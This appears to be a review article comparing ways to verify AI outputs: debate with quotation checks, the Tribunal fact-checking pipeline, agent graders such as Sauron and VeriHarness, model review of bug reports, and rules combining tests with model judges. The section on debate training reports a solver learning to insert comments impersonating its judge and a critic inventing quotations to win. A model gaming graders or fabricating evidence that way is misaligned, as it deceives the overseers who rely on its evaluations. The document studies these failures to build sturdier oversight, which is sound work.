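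Their own version, a collaborative debate, scored 84. It checks quotations by exact match, and the judge's prompt warns that unverified ones may not be trustworthy. The debaters' prompt also changes their goal, requiring them to adopt their opponent's valid points, name a weakness in their own argument, and state how confident they are. If the two models agree at the start, they don't debate. Because so much changed at once, the result doesn't show that the quotation check caused the improvement. The collaborative transcripts were much easier to judge, though. Replacing the judge with another model changed the average score by 0.03 points, compared with almost 23 points for competitive debate.

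Chen and colleagues also have a theoretical account of why competition alone guarantees nothing. Let R(X₀) be the error rate of an ideal judge who sees only the two debaters' initial reasoning, X₀. Let V be the lowest error rate that an ideal judge can guarantee once the debaters compete, allowing for the worst equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater could improve on alone). They prove that

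V = R(X₀).

The judge can always ignore the speeches, so V is at most R(X₀). One possible equilibrium is pure babble, in which the speeches carry no information about the right answer, so V is also at least R(X₀). Economists call this kind of game *cheap talk* because the speakers face no direct penalty for any message they send.

This is a worst case, and it is compatible with the gains that debate produced on the stories. The proof also suggests how a quotation check helps. It lets debaters send any message, whereas a string match denies the "verified" label to words that are not in the text. Debaters can still choose which genuine quotations to show and what to say about them, so the check removes only part of the problem.

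### A rule about unproved theorems

Mathematical arguments often rest on a cited theorem, and the judge may have no document to check it against. For the training experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues instead put a rule in the judge's prompt. A solution may use standard facts from undergraduate mathematics without proof, but the judge must count it as incorrect if it relies on a more advanced result without proving it completely. They also warn the judge that the solver may cite results that don't exist. The judge decides what counts as advanced.

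This restriction is also an instruction to the judge, but it is harder to follow because the judge must notice the offending sentences itself, without a program having marked them.

The prompt included the rule whether or not a critic took part, but without a critic, the judge came to break it as training went on, accepting unjustified claims and assumptions. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%.

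With a critic, the judge still worked through solutions step by step. The critic mainly pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the judge, or quibbled over the wording of the problem, which seldom won. Since the rule was the same with and without the critic, it cannot explain why training with the critic turned out better. More likely, the judge applied the rule better when the critic pointed out violations. Kenton and colleagues didn't test the judge without the rule, so its separate effect is unknown.

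Instructions to the critic also lost their effect during training. The standard prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. But its reward was higher whenever the judge ruled against the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

The old string match would still have been useful for a weakened judge. When Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to bluff. It routinely made up direct quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. The judge had the solution, and a few lines of code could have searched it for each supposed quotation, but neither the judge nor the debaters had any tools. When the solver was given a chance to reply, the judge went back to examining mathematical details,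 even though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

### What a match proves

A successful match proves only that the quoted words occur in the text, not that the quotation preserves their meaning. Because matching ignores punctuation, a debater can quote a character's question "He is a hero?" as "He is a hero" and get the "verified" label. The same label goes to "he is a hero" cut from "Nobody thinks he is a hero". An opponent who notices can quote the rest of the sentence, which is one reason the check works better in a debate than in a consultancy.

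The mistakes people made after reading debates also suggest that marking genuine quotations is not enough. Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind every wrong human verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one verdict. In debates, 67% of the wrong verdicts involved poor choices of quotation by the debater with the right answer, who often left out a line in the story that would have settled the matter. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation, and in 14% it called for a large inference beyond the text. The causes they list for debates do not include a judge believing an invented quotation.

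The string match worked well for its purpose, at least with these debaters, and most of the remaining problems were in selection and interpretation.

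## Can fixed rules turn checked findings into a verdict?

In the debates about science-fiction stories, one judge had to interpret the quotations, weigh the arguments and decide. The Tribunal splits this work between an auditor, which interprets the quotations without reading any arguments, and code, which derives the verdict from the auditor's readings. In the experiments of Pavlíček and colleagues, the Tribunal working alone gave fewer right verdicts than a single model judge. It gave slightly more when it overruled that judge only on claims where it had reached its own verdict.

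### Inside a hearing

A *hearing* is one run of the Tribunal on one claim. It starts with two proposers, the *advocate* and the *challenger*. They get the same prompt except for one line, which instructs the advocate to find the strongest complete case and the challenger to look for counter-evidence, missing qualifications and errors of context. The challenger does not see the advocate's reply. Despite their names, both may propose findings for or against the claim, and the prompt forbids them from inventing an opposing position. A challenger that finds no counter-evidence can return an empty list, whereas a debater assigned the wrong answer still has to argue for it.

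Code then checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites. It ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks, but any other difference, even a dropped comma, makes the quotation fail. A quotation must also have at least two words and eight characters, so a proposer can't quote just the word "not".

The auditor receives every passage in the packet as well as the surviving quotations. It decides whether each finding supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. It also records whether the evidence concerns the same thing, time and quantity as the claim, and whether the quotations cover the whole claim. A refutation must copy the words of the claim that it refutes and cite words stating an incompatible fact, so a lack of evidence cannot refute anything. A numerical comparison must give the period of each figure, and that period must appear in the claim.

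The auditor's prompt also requires a note on every passage in the packet, including those that nobody quoted. These notes can shape the written explanation but never count as findings. If both proposers miss the decisive passage, it cannot affect the verdict, even if the auditor notices it.

Code records the admitted findings in a list called the *ledger* and applies this rule:

| Admitted findings that support the claim | Admitted findings that refute it | Outcome |
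| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | None | Supported |
| None | At least one | Refuted |
| At least one | At least one | Conflicting evidence, unless something in the evidence resolves the conflict |
| None | None | Abstention |

Ten supporting findings count the same as one, so a proposer gains nothing by presenting more than one. By contrast, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained could win by writing more.

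The rule cannot certify a verdict of "not enough information", so the Tribunal can be right about such a claim only by abstaining. It also almost never certifies "conflicting evidence", which was the verdict on 2 of 958 certificates across every version that Pavlíček and colleagues tested. Since 45 of their 300 claims were conflicting, a Tribunal working alone could in practice get no more than about 255 right.

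### Hiding the proposer's opinion from the auditor

An auditor's agreement that a quotation refutes a claim is stronger evidence if the auditor doesn't know that the proposer offered it as a refutation. The auditor then has to work out the relation for itself, whereas one that knew could simply accept the proposer's reading.

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who showed that a random earlier score lowers a judge's own scores, also measured its effect on acceptance, which they defined as a score of at least 4 out of 5. With a low earlier score in the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 22 percentage points fewer texts and GPT-4.1 accepted 14 points fewer. In the message-sorting task, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections. But two of the Llama models showed no clear change in acceptance, and scores for code reviews hardly moved. Hiding the proposed relation avoids the problem and only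 requires leaving a field out of the prompt.

Pavlíček and colleagues cite this result as their reason for blind auditing. They did not run a version in which the auditor knew the proposed relation, so their experiment doesn't measure how much blinding helped. With a small model in every role, the auditor read the opposite of what the proposer intended in 27 of 388 findings. Code drops such findings instead of counting them for the opposite side. In another 129, the auditor found neither support nor refutation, and in 24 it agreed with the proposer but a rule about inferences blocked the finding.

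### What 300 claims showed

The claims come from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence. Each packet mixed the answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had written for the claim with answers written for other claims on similar topics. No model could search for anything else, so the test covered only how models read the evidence they were given.

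The main models were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (9B and 27B). The Tribunal uses several model calls per claim, so Pavlíček and colleagues also tried asking the 9B judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict. Their other comparison was *replacement*, in which the judge's verdict stands unless there is a Tribunal certificate, which overrides it.

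| Procedure | Right verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9B judge, asked once | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| 9B judge, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone, 9B in every role | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge with replacement by that Tribunal | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |
| 27B judge, asked once | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |

Replacement and the vote of five had similar costs, and each gained about three percentage points over the single judge, with wide uncertainty ranges (0 to 6 points for replacement, 0.3 to 6.7 for the vote). That gain is small, given that the single judge and the vote differed in correctness on 8% of the claims even though they differ only in repetition and the order of the passages. For accuracy alone, these results give no reason to prefer the Tribunal to asking the same model again.

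On the 166 claims that received a certificate, replacing the judge's verdict with the certificate's raised the number of correct verdicts from 121 to 130. The replacement corrected 16 wrong verdicts and overturned 7 right ones. The certificate and the judge gave the same verdict on 132 of the 166 claims.

Before the experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues decided that a safe replacement should overturn at most 2% of the judge's correct verdicts. All six assignments of models to roles exceeded that limit, overturning 3.8% to 5.1%. Across the six, 77% to 81% of certificates were correct, and 44% to 49% of hearings ended in abstention.

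The 27B judge did worse than the 9B judge because it declined to decide more often. It answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge, although when it did decide, it was right slightly more often (81% against 75%). Certificates from the best assignment raised its correct verdicts from 156 to 186, the same number the 9B judge reached alone with about a fifth of the tokens.

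These are small open models with their reasoning output switched off, and the researchers had developed the prompts on the 9B model. The result shows that a large gain from replacing a judge can come from starting with a weak one, but it doesn't establish that smaller judges are generally better.

The certificates may look better than they would in use, partly because the evidence was fixed. In an earlier comparison, the team let the Tribunal search archived web pages for two sets of 100 claims. It was right on 47 and 36 claims, against 50 and 39 for the judge, and used about 12 or 13 model calls per claim, compared with fewer than 4 for the judge. Between 8 and 11 hearings in each set failed before reaching a result.

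The other is that the researchers scored the label on a certificate, not the reasoning behind it. In the second set of the earlier comparison, replacement corrected three of the judge's verdicts, but the team read them and found that two rested on unsound reasoning. So at most 77% to 81% of certificates, the share with the right label, have sound findings. Pavlíček and colleagues want independent readers to examine the findings next. Until then, the Tribunal's main advantage over a vote, a record that a person can inspect, is plausible but untested.

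### The auditor largely decides

The researchers varied the models in the proposing and auditing roles to see which role mattered more. Two hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of the claims, regardless of which models had proposed the findings. When the proposers stayed the same and the auditor changed between the 9B and 27B models, the hearings ended the same way on only 72% to 75%.

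With the same 9B proposers, the 9B auditor admitted 106 supporting findings and the 27B auditor admitted 68. The larger model was as unlikely to find support when auditing as when judging. Nvidia's Nemotron was by far the weakest judge in the study, with 99 correct verdicts, but it did no visible harm as the challenger. An auditor from a different company's model family didn't make the certificates more reliable.

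This is partly because the packets were short and every model had the same one, so a proposer could contribute only its choice of quotations. In a task where proposers have to search thousands of pages, a poor proposer could leave the auditor with nothing useful to read. When the evidence is fixed, though, it makes sense to choose the auditor carefully, based on how it judges similar claims rather than on its size.

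The researchers also ran the procedure on packets after removing all the evidence written for the claim. Only passages about other claims remained, so the expected result was no verdict. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal with 9B in every role decided 38, a difference too small to be sure of. The Tribunal with a 27B auditor decided 25, and the 27B judge alone decided 21.

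Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, because a passage about a similar claim can still be relevant, and between 63% and 81% of them matched the fact-checkers' label. But requiring genuine quotes did little to stop the Tribunal from deciding. Stricter models decided less often whether or not they had the evidence, and Pavlíček and colleagues found no model that distinguished the two cases well.

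### Bacon, tourism and a prank website

Three claims show how a verdict can depend on the auditor's standards, on a rule, or on a passage that is about something else.

The first claim, which the fact-checkers labelled "supported", is that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque received eight months in jail. The only relevant passage in the packet describes a pair who threw rashers of bacon at a man and were each sentenced to eight months in prison, but it doesn't name them. The 9B judge called this "a minor gap" and answered "supported". The 27B judge answered "not enough information" because nothing linked the names to the event. Similarly, both versions of the Tribunal with a 9B auditor issued a certificate, while all four with a larger auditor abstained.

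The larger models were following their instructions more literally than the human annotators would have. The prompts require evidence for the whole claim, including the names. Code can require the auditor to confirm this coverage, but the auditor decides what counts as coverage. Whether a missing name matters depends on the purpose. A reader checking the story may accept the passage, but a court checking the men's identities should not.

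The Kenya claim, that tourism forms 24% of the country's GDP, went wrong at a different point. The packet has three figures, 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and the two Qwen judges and Google's Gemma all correctly answered "refuted". With the 27B model in every role, both proposers quoted the three figures, and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But the auditor gave the comparison the period 2017 to 2020, and the claim mentions no period, so the rule on numerical comparisons blocked the finding. The hearing ended in abstention, as did those of the other five versions.

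The rule exists because a figure for 2017 can't refute a claim about today if the quantity changes from year to year, and the researchers had written it with web pages in mind. The caution would have been reasonable if the claim had said 11%. But tourism's share would have had to more than double for 24% to be right, and the rule applies regardless of the size of the gap. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, from the same team, a program's rules likewise discarded 18 decisive verdicts on claims whose packets contained the decisive evidence.

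The prank-website certificate, for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, came from the condition without evidence. The misleading passage answered a question about where "this statement" had been released, but the question was about an unrelated news story. The 9B auditor took "this statement" to mean the claim about animals, so it interpreted the passage to mean that the claim came from a prank website.

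Each check worked as designed, since the quotation was genuine, two readings agreed, and code found a refuting finding and no supporting one. The error was in what the passage was about, which the packet did not record. The 9B and 27B judges had both sensibly declined to decide, and replacement would have changed their answers to a wrong "refuted". In the Kenya case, replacement leaves the judge's correct answer unchanged, and the failed hearing only wastes computing time. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest storing each passage with a statement of what it is about, which would directly address the prank-website error, but they have not tested it.

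### Letting a model propose the verdict

The Tribunal derives its verdict from a table because a fact-check has only a few possible outcomes. Grading an AI agent's work is messier. Tasks in the tests by Sanayei and colleagues had an average of 26 criteria, ranging from a stored number to whether the agent acted in the right order. Their system, Sauron, lets a model propose a verdict on each criterion but accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it.

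In their worked example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report, and the agent replies only that it has done so. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. The investigating model finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account records. Once both values pass their checks, they support a verdict of "unmet". The output includes a receipt that lists the verified claims behind the verdict.

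A proposed verdict needs at least one verified claim, so the investigating model can't pass or fail the agent on a hunch. Some checks look for omissions. If a criterion includes the word "all" or "every", a separate model call can check whether the verified claims cover every instance. To show that the agent never used a particular tool, the program looks through all the recorded tool calls, since a search may return nothing only because it was done poorly.

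Sauron's second reader is less blind than the Tribunal's auditor, because it sees the assertion and only has to judge whether the cited material fully supports it. No one has compared the two kinds of question in the same system, so it is unclear how much the difference matters.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 tasks in which an agent acted as a personal assistant, comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria. They scored it by F1, which here combines the share of unmet criteria a verifier catches with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96. The next-best verifier, Gandalf, which inspects the final files but not the record of what the agent did, scored 0.92 and cost 30% more ($388 against $298). Sauron also scored highest with each of the other seven models they tried.

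They then planted failures in other recordings, such as removing a tool call the agent needed or adding a false claim of success, and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the failures and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. A version of Gandalf that had the full record caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

Much less of this performance comes from verifying claims than the design might suggest. The researchers switched off one part at a time on a smaller set of 860 criteria, where the full system also scored 0.96:

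| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost compared with the full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access to the record of the agent's actions | −0.15 | The same |
| No second reader for claims that need interpretation | −0.03 | 34% lower |
| No checking of claims at all | −0.03 | 40% lower |
| No direct comparison of exact values (the second reader checks them instead) | 0.00 | About the same |

Looking in the right place mattered five times as much as checking the investigating model's reported findings. That is probably specific to a capable and cooperative investigating model, which has no incentive to misreport. The agents in these tests were not trying to fool Sauron, and the researchers say that text written to sway a verifier can still mislead its model-based checks. The 0.03 gain could be much larger against an agent trained to exploit the grader, but no one has tested this.

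Most of the remaining errors, like the one in the bacon case, came from the standard of proof. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human ones on 65 criteria, and on 48 of those Sauron applied the criterion more strictly. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", which the annotators accepted and Sauron did not. All but three of the 65 disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Better checking of evidence would not have resolved these cases, but clearer criteria might have.

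### Code that grades an agent's work

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the Tribunal's kind of rule to agents. Models write the list of requirements, propose checks, run them and review the results. Only code computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass.

The model that writes the final requirements sees the task and information about the starting files, but is blinded to everything the agent produced. Otherwise, an agent that had done only half the work could persuade it that half was enough, for example by describing the goal as passing the provided tests.

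Each requirement gets a check, and the review of the check reports that the requirement holds, is refuted, could not be checked in the available environment, or that the check itself failed. Code combines the results as follows:

- If conclusive evidence refutes any essential requirement, the verdict is "refuted".
- If every requirement holds, the verdict is "verified", or "supported" if some of the evidence is weaker.
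- If the requirements that could be checked hold but others could not be checked, the verdict is "partial".
- If a check crashed, timed out or did not pass its review, the verdict is "unverified".

The verdict is also "unverified" if the only evidence is the agent's recorded tool output, even when every requirement appears to hold. At least one check has to examine the files the agent delivered. A flaw in the agent's explanation doesn't refute the result by itself, since a badly explained program can still work.

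Sun and colleagues used these verdicts to choose among five attempts at each of 89 programming and system tasks. Of the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, they counted the choice as right on 30, compared with 24 for a method that had the same model score the written records of the attempts. When attempts tied for first, the choice counted as right if any of them passed. This rule may favor the new method, because its five grades of verdict can produce many more ties than a fine-grained score.

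### An adjudicator that may leave a point open

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the model. It produces a finished piece of work, such as a report or spreadsheet, from ten attempts by one model. The same model then acts as verifier, with access to the source files but not to any reference answers.

Comparing the attempts shows where to look for errors. On a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, the researchers examined the facts and figures that Claude Opus 4.8 gave in its ten attempts. When all ten agreed, the shared answer was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. Taking the most common answer would therefore discard many right answers and leave the shared errors uncorrected.

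VeriHarness investigates the two situations separately. A *resolver* looks for evidence that settles disagreements, and a *challenger* tries to refute what all the attempts share, including things they all left out. Neither sees the other's work. In the worked example, the task is to report a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, one takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the amount in dollars. The resolver finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger finds from the source's metadata that the currency is euros. None of the attempts gives the correct answer, 120 million euros.

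The adjudicator is the same model in a fresh context, without the conversations that led to the findings. It reads the two evidence records, the task and the ten attempts. It can uphold a finding, overturn it or leave it unresolved. It then chooses the attempt with the fewest proven defects, corrects it where the evidence supports a change, and lists whatever remains open.

This controls what the adjudicator reads more than how it decides. The program separates the contexts, but the model judges whether the evidence is sufficient. The adjudicator also sees the attempts, including all their unverified prose. By the Tribunal's standard, the admission rule is an instruction to the model, because no code rejects a correction that lacks sufficient evidence.

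The results were good all the same. The researchers averaged the scores from five benchmarks of office and programming work:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, on average | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| A model with the same tools chooses an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness chooses an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| A model with the same tools chooses and corrects an attempt | 50.7 | 53.1 |
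| VeriHarness chooses and corrects an attempt | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Access to the source files alone gave about half the gain in choosing an attempt. The rest came from the division of labour and from a library of written checking procedures, such as testing whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. With Opus, the result fell by 2.3 points without the library and by 0.8 points when the two investigations ran in one context. Every version gave the adjudicator a fresh context, so its separate effect is unknown.

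Most of the gain from choosing among attempts came from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. In the banking, law and consulting tasks, Opus's choices scored 6.1 points above the average attempt where the answers differed, but only 0.6 points above it where all ten matched. The challenger never refuted a shared claim that was right. But in about 70% of the cases where it upheld a shared error, it had checked a correct earlier step and the error was in a later one. Accurate checks can therefore support a wrong answer if they stop before the step that contains the error.

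VeriHarness is affordable for work of this kind. Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus, and choosing and correcting it cost about three times as much in total. These figures exclude the cost of producing the ten attempts.

### When nothing gets through

Suppose a typo excludes reviewer A's finding about the `average` function, nobody runs the code, and no other finding is admitted. Each design does something different next:

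| Design | Outcome when too little is admitted | What happens to the function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tribunal alone | Abstention | It has no verdict, and someone else must decide |
| Tribunal with replacement | The judge's earlier verdict stands | It passes if the judge believed reviewer B |
| Sauron | The criterion is unmet, with a marker that evidence is missing | It fails if the criterion is "handles an empty list" |
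| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Unverified | It ranks below a partly verified version and above a refuted one |
| VeriHarness | The point stays open in the record | It stays as it is in the chosen attempt, with a note |

The choice of default verdict can matter more than the checks. The Tribunal alone and the Tribunal with replacement use the same certificates, yet they gave 164 and 195 right verdicts. The hearing abstained on 132 claims, leaving them without a certificate. Treating those abstentions as "not enough information" was right 34 times, while keeping the judge's verdict was right 63 times. Two failed hearings account for the other two claims in the gap. Most of the loss came from the default, so a designer who saw only the result for the Tribunal alone might have worked on improving the auditor rather than changing the default.

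But those scores treat an abstention and a false statement as equally bad. The judge was right on only 48% of the claims where the Tribunal abstained, compared with 73% of those where it issued a certificate. Some of that difference arises because the Tribunal abstained on many of the claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, which are harder for a judge too. Even so, anyone relying on the output would want to know which verdicts came with a certificate. Replacement can keep that information if the system labels the verdicts that no finding supports, but a single unlabeled list of 300 verdicts hides it.

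Under Sauron's instructions, the investigating model may not abstain and must explain in a note for human reviewers what evidence was missing. Sanayei and colleagues describe "unmet" as the conservative default, which is true when a criterion describes something the agent should have done.

Some of their criteria describe misconduct, however, so "met" means the misconduct took place. For a criterion such as "the agent changed a subscription without permission", the same default clears the agent when evidence is missing. Reversing the default for those criteria would make it conservative for both kinds of criteria, but it would also penalise agents for misconduct that no one had found. In the test on 2,586 criteria, only two of the 65 disagreements with human verdicts came from an exhausted budget, so the default made little difference there. It would matter more where poor records left more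 criteria unresolved.

*FinVerify* (2026), a system that checks the work of financial agents, uses code to accept an output only if every required check passes, and to reject it only if a deterministic check (one that gives the same result every time, without a model's opinion) proves a violation. It abstains in all other cases, including when a learned model reports a failure. This avoids rejecting an output on a model's judgment alone, but it also means the system abstains on any violation that only a model can recognise.

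Which default makes sense depends on who uses the result. If a person can review the unresolved cases, abstaining shows them which ones to check. An automatic training process needs a score for every attempt, so it will turn an abstention into a number even if the designer hasn't chosen one. A report can't leave out revenue because a point about it is unresolved, so VeriHarness prints both readings where the format has room. If a spreadsheet has only one cell for the answer, VeriHarness enters the reading the adjudicator prefers and notes the doubt in the accompanying record, which a reader who opens only the spreadsheet will not see.

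## How should tests and proofs be combined with a model's opinion?

Every verdict in the Tribunal depends on how a model reads a passage. An executed test or a machine-checked proof depends less on a model's opinion, but models usually have an opinion before there is any result. A designer has to decide what happens when the opinion and the result disagree, and whether an opinion can decide the verdict before a test or proof check is run.

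### Ten reviewers and one test

Models can report software flaws much faster than maintainers can check them, and many of the reports are plausible but wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their scheme of rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of genuine ones below 5%. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a procedure for filtering such reports, which took shape over 31 days of searching seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. It works like this:

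1. Several models search different parts of the software, each with different background material, such as a list of past flaws. Before reporting a candidate flaw, a model must explain why it might not be exploitable.
2. In Stage A, one model argues that the candidate is real and two others try to refute it. Those two see only the claim, so the argument for it can't sway them. The candidate survives if neither refutes it from the code and the first model gives a plausible way to exploit it.
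3. Stage B repeats this with two models arguing for the candidate and three against, and deliberately gives them different amounts of background.
4. In Stage C, a model tries to trigger the flaw in a running copy of the software.
5. In Stage D, a model from a different family reads a short summary and criticises the finding afresh.

A person reviews what is left and can overrule the models. The procedure rejected about 135 of about 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal estimates that Stage A rejected 63% of the candidates and Stage B rejected 42% of the remainder. Those two stages alone would account for about 135 rejections, but Agarwal also credits about five to Stage D, so the split between stages is only approximate.

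Stage C exists because of an earlier mistake. Agarwal had deployed more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. They reported a *padding oracle*, a weakness in how software responds to altered copies of an encrypted message. If the software responds differently when the decrypted data happens to have the right format, an attacker can send many altered copies and gradually work out the original. Ten dedicated reviewers, one of them a stronger model acting as arbiter, unanimously confirmed the flaw. (Agarwal also describes all 80 or more agents as endorsing it, but the detailed account counts ten reviewers.)

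The flaw did not exist. The agents had assumed that a correctly formatted message always yields the real key, which is true only of the original message. An altered copy with the right format yields a wrong key, and a later check rejects it in the same way as a badly formatted copy. When a fresh instance of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing. More reviewers would probably not have helped, since they were likely to share the assumption.

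### The opposite mistake

Agarwal's reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw. In lcms2, a library that converts colours between devices, the models found a calculation whose result could be too large for the space set aside for it. The reviewers dismissed it because triggering the flaw seemed to need a 174-megabyte file, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. A person overruled them and had another model search for smaller files that would trigger it. The model found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw is now listed in the public register of known vulnerabilities.

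The reviewers dismissed this finding by argument, although no test had counted against it. A candidate that fails in Stage A or B never reaches the stage where a model runs anything, so the procedure can use a test to correct a mistaken endorsement, but only a person can correct a mistaken rejection.

Nobody knows how many of the 135 rejected candidates were real, because Agarwal did not measure recall, the share of real flaws that survive. The account also comes from one expert, who reconstructed the stages afterwards from a practice that kept changing and did not test what happens when a stage is missing. The choice of target may have mattered more than the procedure, since about 15 agents found two registered vulnerabilities in one small library, while more than 80 found none in Chrome.

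*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) measured what such reviews discard. The system looks for flaws in the part of a chip that checks a computer's other software before it runs. Models audit each file, a sceptical reviewer dismisses weak findings, another model writes a test for each remaining finding, and the reviewer then looks at the test and its output. To measure recall, the researchers ran the system on a version that still contained 34 security flaws, which maintainers fixed after the models' training data ended.

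| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known flaws the auditors found | 18 | 19 |
| Of these, dismissed by the reviewer | 8 | 2 |
| Known flaws left at the end | 10 | 17 |
| Best result from a single model without review | 7 | 12 |

With the weaker model, the reviewer discarded eight real flaws, nearly half of those found, and seven of them were discarded before anyone had written a test. Review still improved the reports that people had to read. In a separate scan with the same model, maintainers confirmed all 24 findings that were still open at the end, compared with 67% to 79% of the findings they labelled from single models. That scan cost about $180 per run, compared with less than $5 for the single models.

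### What a failed test should mean

When a test exists, Mjolnir has a model report whether its test reproduced the flaw. A program then checks that the model ran something in the project's own test system and changed only test files. Without that check, a model could "prove" a flaw by weakening the safeguard it claims is broken. The program can lower the model's claim to "unverified" but can never raise it. Similarly, in *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on communication protocols, a model's review cannot promote a case that failed the automatic threshold.

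The program ignores whether the test passed, because a test can pass either by triggering the flaw or by confirming that the software behaves properly. A model has to read the test to tell which happened.

A finding stays open as unverified after a failed test unless the attempt uncovers a safeguard that blocks the attack. Some flaws depend on physical hardware that the test system cannot reproduce, so a failed test is often weak evidence that the flaw is absent. In two of the projects, maintainers confirmed all 15 findings that had a successful test and three of the four that did not.

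Successful tests can also mislead. On another project, maintainers rejected a finding because the test had used a software stand-in for part of the chip, and the real hardware blocks the access that the stand-in allowed. Agarwal reports that a test for wolfSSL, another encryption library, seemed to detect a leak but had detected only its own calculation.

### When both have to pass

A rule that lets code lower a model's claim but never raise it has a short mathematical justification, which *Bounded Loops* sets out for a test combined with a model judge. Take a batch of outputs, some defective and some sound. Let α be the share of defective outputs that a procedure passes (its false accepts) and β the share of sound outputs that it rejects (its false rejects). If an output passes only when the test and the model both pass it, then

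α(both) ≤ α(test) and β(both) ≥ β(test).

The proof assumes that the outputs are fixed and that each is labeled sound or defective before any check runs. Every defective output that passes both the test and the model's check would also pass the test alone, so requiring both cannot raise the share of defective outputs that get through. Every sound output that the test rejects is still rejected when the model's check is added, and the model may reject others, so requiring both cannot lower the share of sound outputs that are rejected.

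The proof assumes nothing about the model, which could be biased, careless or under an attacker's control. To see what the inequalities permit, suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs are defective and 800 are sound. These figures are invented:

| Rule | Defective outputs passed, of 200 | Sound outputs rejected, of 800 | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test alone | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Model alone | 50 | 80 | 130 |
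| Both must pass | 12 | 86 | 98 |
| Either may pass | 68 | 2 | 70 |

Requiring both cuts false accepts from 30 to 12 but adds 78 false rejects, so total mistakes more than double. The guarantee covers false accepts, not accuracy. In this example, adding the model is worthwhile only if passing a defective output does at least 4.3 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one (78 divided by 18).

If passing either check is enough, the inequalities reverse. The model can approve outputs that fail the test but cannot reject any that pass it, so compared with the test alone, false accepts can only rise and false rejects can only fall. The difference between the two rules is greatest when someone manipulates the model into approving everything. Requiring both checks then gives the same results as the test alone, which passes 30 defective outputs, while accepting either check passes all 200. Under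 the "either" rule, a persuasive reviewer B could get the averaging function approved even after `average([])` had crashed. The software that accompanies *Bounded Loops* returns an error if a user tries to combine checks without requiring all of them to pass.

A veto may also fail to stop any defective outputs. If the model in the example passed the same 30 defective outputs as the test, requiring outputs to pass both would let all 30 through and still reject the 78 extra sound ones. Xu proves a similar result for verdicts on claims. Adding a veto to a confidence threshold can only reduce the number of claims on which a system takes a side, so any improvement has to come from blocking wrong verdicts.

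The proof also assumes that the outputs are fixed, but an agent usually gets another try after a rejection, so the guarantee holds for any single attempt but may not hold over a whole run. Suppose the agent's first attempt is sound and passes the test, but the model wrongly rejects it, and the second attempt contains a defect that neither check notices. The test alone would have accepted the sound attempt, so adding the model made the final result worse.

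### How good is the test?

A guarantee that false accepts will be no worse than the test's own is of little use if the test is poor. *Bounded Loops* reports on a catalogue of 69 tasks for agents, such as completing a privacy policy or removing passwords from code, each with a fixed check. The researchers deliberately damaged correct outputs to test the checks, and found 47 faults in checks that had already passed review. After they repaired these, the checks rejected all 209 damaged outputs.

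The researchers then kept the same checks but tried a new kind of damage. The mechanical damage in the old test set had destroyed whole files, whereas the new damage removed the content and kept the structure. This time 14 of 60 ruined outputs (23%) passed. Three checks for legal documents accepted headings with nothing under them, including the headings of a data-processing agreement. So the earlier score of zero mainly showed that the researchers had fixed every fault their old damage could reveal.

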